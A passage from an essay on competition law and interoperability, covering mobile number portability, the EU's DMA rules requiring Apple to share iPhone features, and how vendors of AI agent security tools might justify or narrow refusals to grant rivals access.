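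From November 2003, Americans could keep their mobile numbers when they changed company. Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that within seven months average prices had fallen by about 1 percent for plans with the fewest minutes, 5 percent for medium plans and 7 percent for the largest plans, whose users had the most to gain from a better offer.

AWS's refund rule resembles the old 800 numbers because the supplier's identity is built into something the customer wants to keep. In the refund rule, that identity is an AWS address for the gateway. A shared directory could solve part of the problem for agents too, by letting an agent keep its name when its host changes. But a policy rule can have different meanings in different engines, unlike a telephone number, which means the same thing on every network. Regulators can't expect prices to fall as much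 if customers can move the rule but still have to test what it does.

### Apple's duty to share iPhone features

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Apple to let other companies use the same features of the iPhone's operating system and hardware as Apple's own products, free of charge. In March 2025 the Commission specified what this meant for nine features that connect the phone to other devices. For example, a watch from another maker should be able to show iPhone notifications as an Apple Watch does. A second decision set out how Apple must handle requests for further features.

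Apple objected that other companies could use these features to collect sensitive information. A notification might contain a private message or a login code, and the list of Wi-Fi networks a phone has joined could reveal that its owner had visited a particular hospital. Apple protects some of this information so that even Apple can't read it, but it can't control what another company does with its copy. The Commission answered that people should be able to choose another company's device and give it permission.

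Apple also held back some new features in the EU. It introduced live translation through AirPods elsewhere in September 2025 but not in the EU until December, and blamed the delay on the extra engineering needed to comply with the DMA. iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, launched elsewhere in 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU at the end of 2025.

The iPhone had automatically shared its saved Wi-Fi networks with the Apple Watch, and the Commission wanted other companies' devices to receive them too. Apple said in November 2025 that it would instead stop sharing them with its own watch in the EU. This put competitors on equal terms without giving them access to the networks. Microsoft's 2009 commitments on Windows also allowed this kind of response.

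In July 2026 Apple lost its challenge to the Digital Markets Act gatekeeper designations of the iPhone's operating system and the App Store, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026). It has challenged the detailed interoperability decisions in a separate case.

Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so it won't give competitors the same right to the inner functions of AWS or Azure. Faisal reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said when designating the two services that cloud providers might face interoperability requirements in future. If a vendor responded to such a rule as Apple did, European customers might have to wait for a new protection against prompt injection, which could be more harmful than waiting for a translation feature.

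### When security justifies a refusal

Laws that force companies to share access usually make an exception for security. The DMA lets Apple take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the integrity of its system, as long as it can justify them. The Data Act doesn't require a provider to compromise the security of its service or its customers. Vendors need such exceptions because an enforcement layer that admits every outside program would soon be unable to enforce its rules, but a vendor could use the same exceptions to keep out a competitor.

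A natural first question is whether the vendor's own product has the access it refuses to others. Nvidia's Argus reads a server's memory from the DPU, so Nvidia would have to explain why a competitor's product could not. If Nvidia let no software do this, a security company would have little reason to complain about being refused. Nvidia might reasonably answer that it can test Argus together with the hardware, while a careless outsider could expose every password in the server's memory. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed that a supplier with privileged access can do great damage without bad intentions.

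Even then, Nvidia could often give the competitor a less dangerous form of access. Argus could report whether the agent's software still matched the approved version without revealing the contents of memory. Or Nvidia could require outside testing and release updates to a few servers first. Refusing all access is harder to justify when a narrower form would meet the competitor's need.

| Request to the vendor | Security reason to refuse | Safer way to meet it |
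|---|---|---|
| Copy an agent's private key to another cloud | Anyone who obtained the copy could impersonate the agent | Issue a new key at the new provider |
| Let a rival policy engine decide requests | A faulty engine could approve harmful actions | Require both engines to approve |
| Reveal how the attack-scoring model works | Attackers could learn to avoid detection | Let an independent auditor test it |
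| Export the retailer's past decisions | The log may contain customers' personal data | Encrypt the export and confirm who is asking for it |

If both engines had to approve an action, a customer could use a competitor's engine to make the controls stricter but never looser, much as with Linux's security modules. For example, the agent would not pay a refund if the two engines disagreed about it. This arrangement would not satisfy a customer who wanted to replace the vendor's engine completely, but it would let the customer try another one at little risk.

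A vendor that has just found a serious flaw in an interface may need to close it to everyone for a few weeks while it fixes the flaw. If the vendor then restores access for its own product but not for its competitors' products, security no longer explains the difference.

Someone also has to judge these claims. The vendor understands the system best but profits from keeping rivals out. A rival profits from being let in and won't bear all the damage if its software fails. Regulators are more neutral, but they are slow and may have to rely on the companies for technical advice. The Commission took six months to specify Apple's nine features after opening the proceedings in September 2024, and an agent gateway could change several times in that period.

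A vendor could speed this up by agreeing in advance on tests that any outside engine must pass and having an independent laboratory run them. It could submit its own engine to the same tests. If a competitor's engine then allowed a forged request that the vendor's engine blocked, customers would have a concrete reason to accept the refusal, and the competitor would know what to fix.
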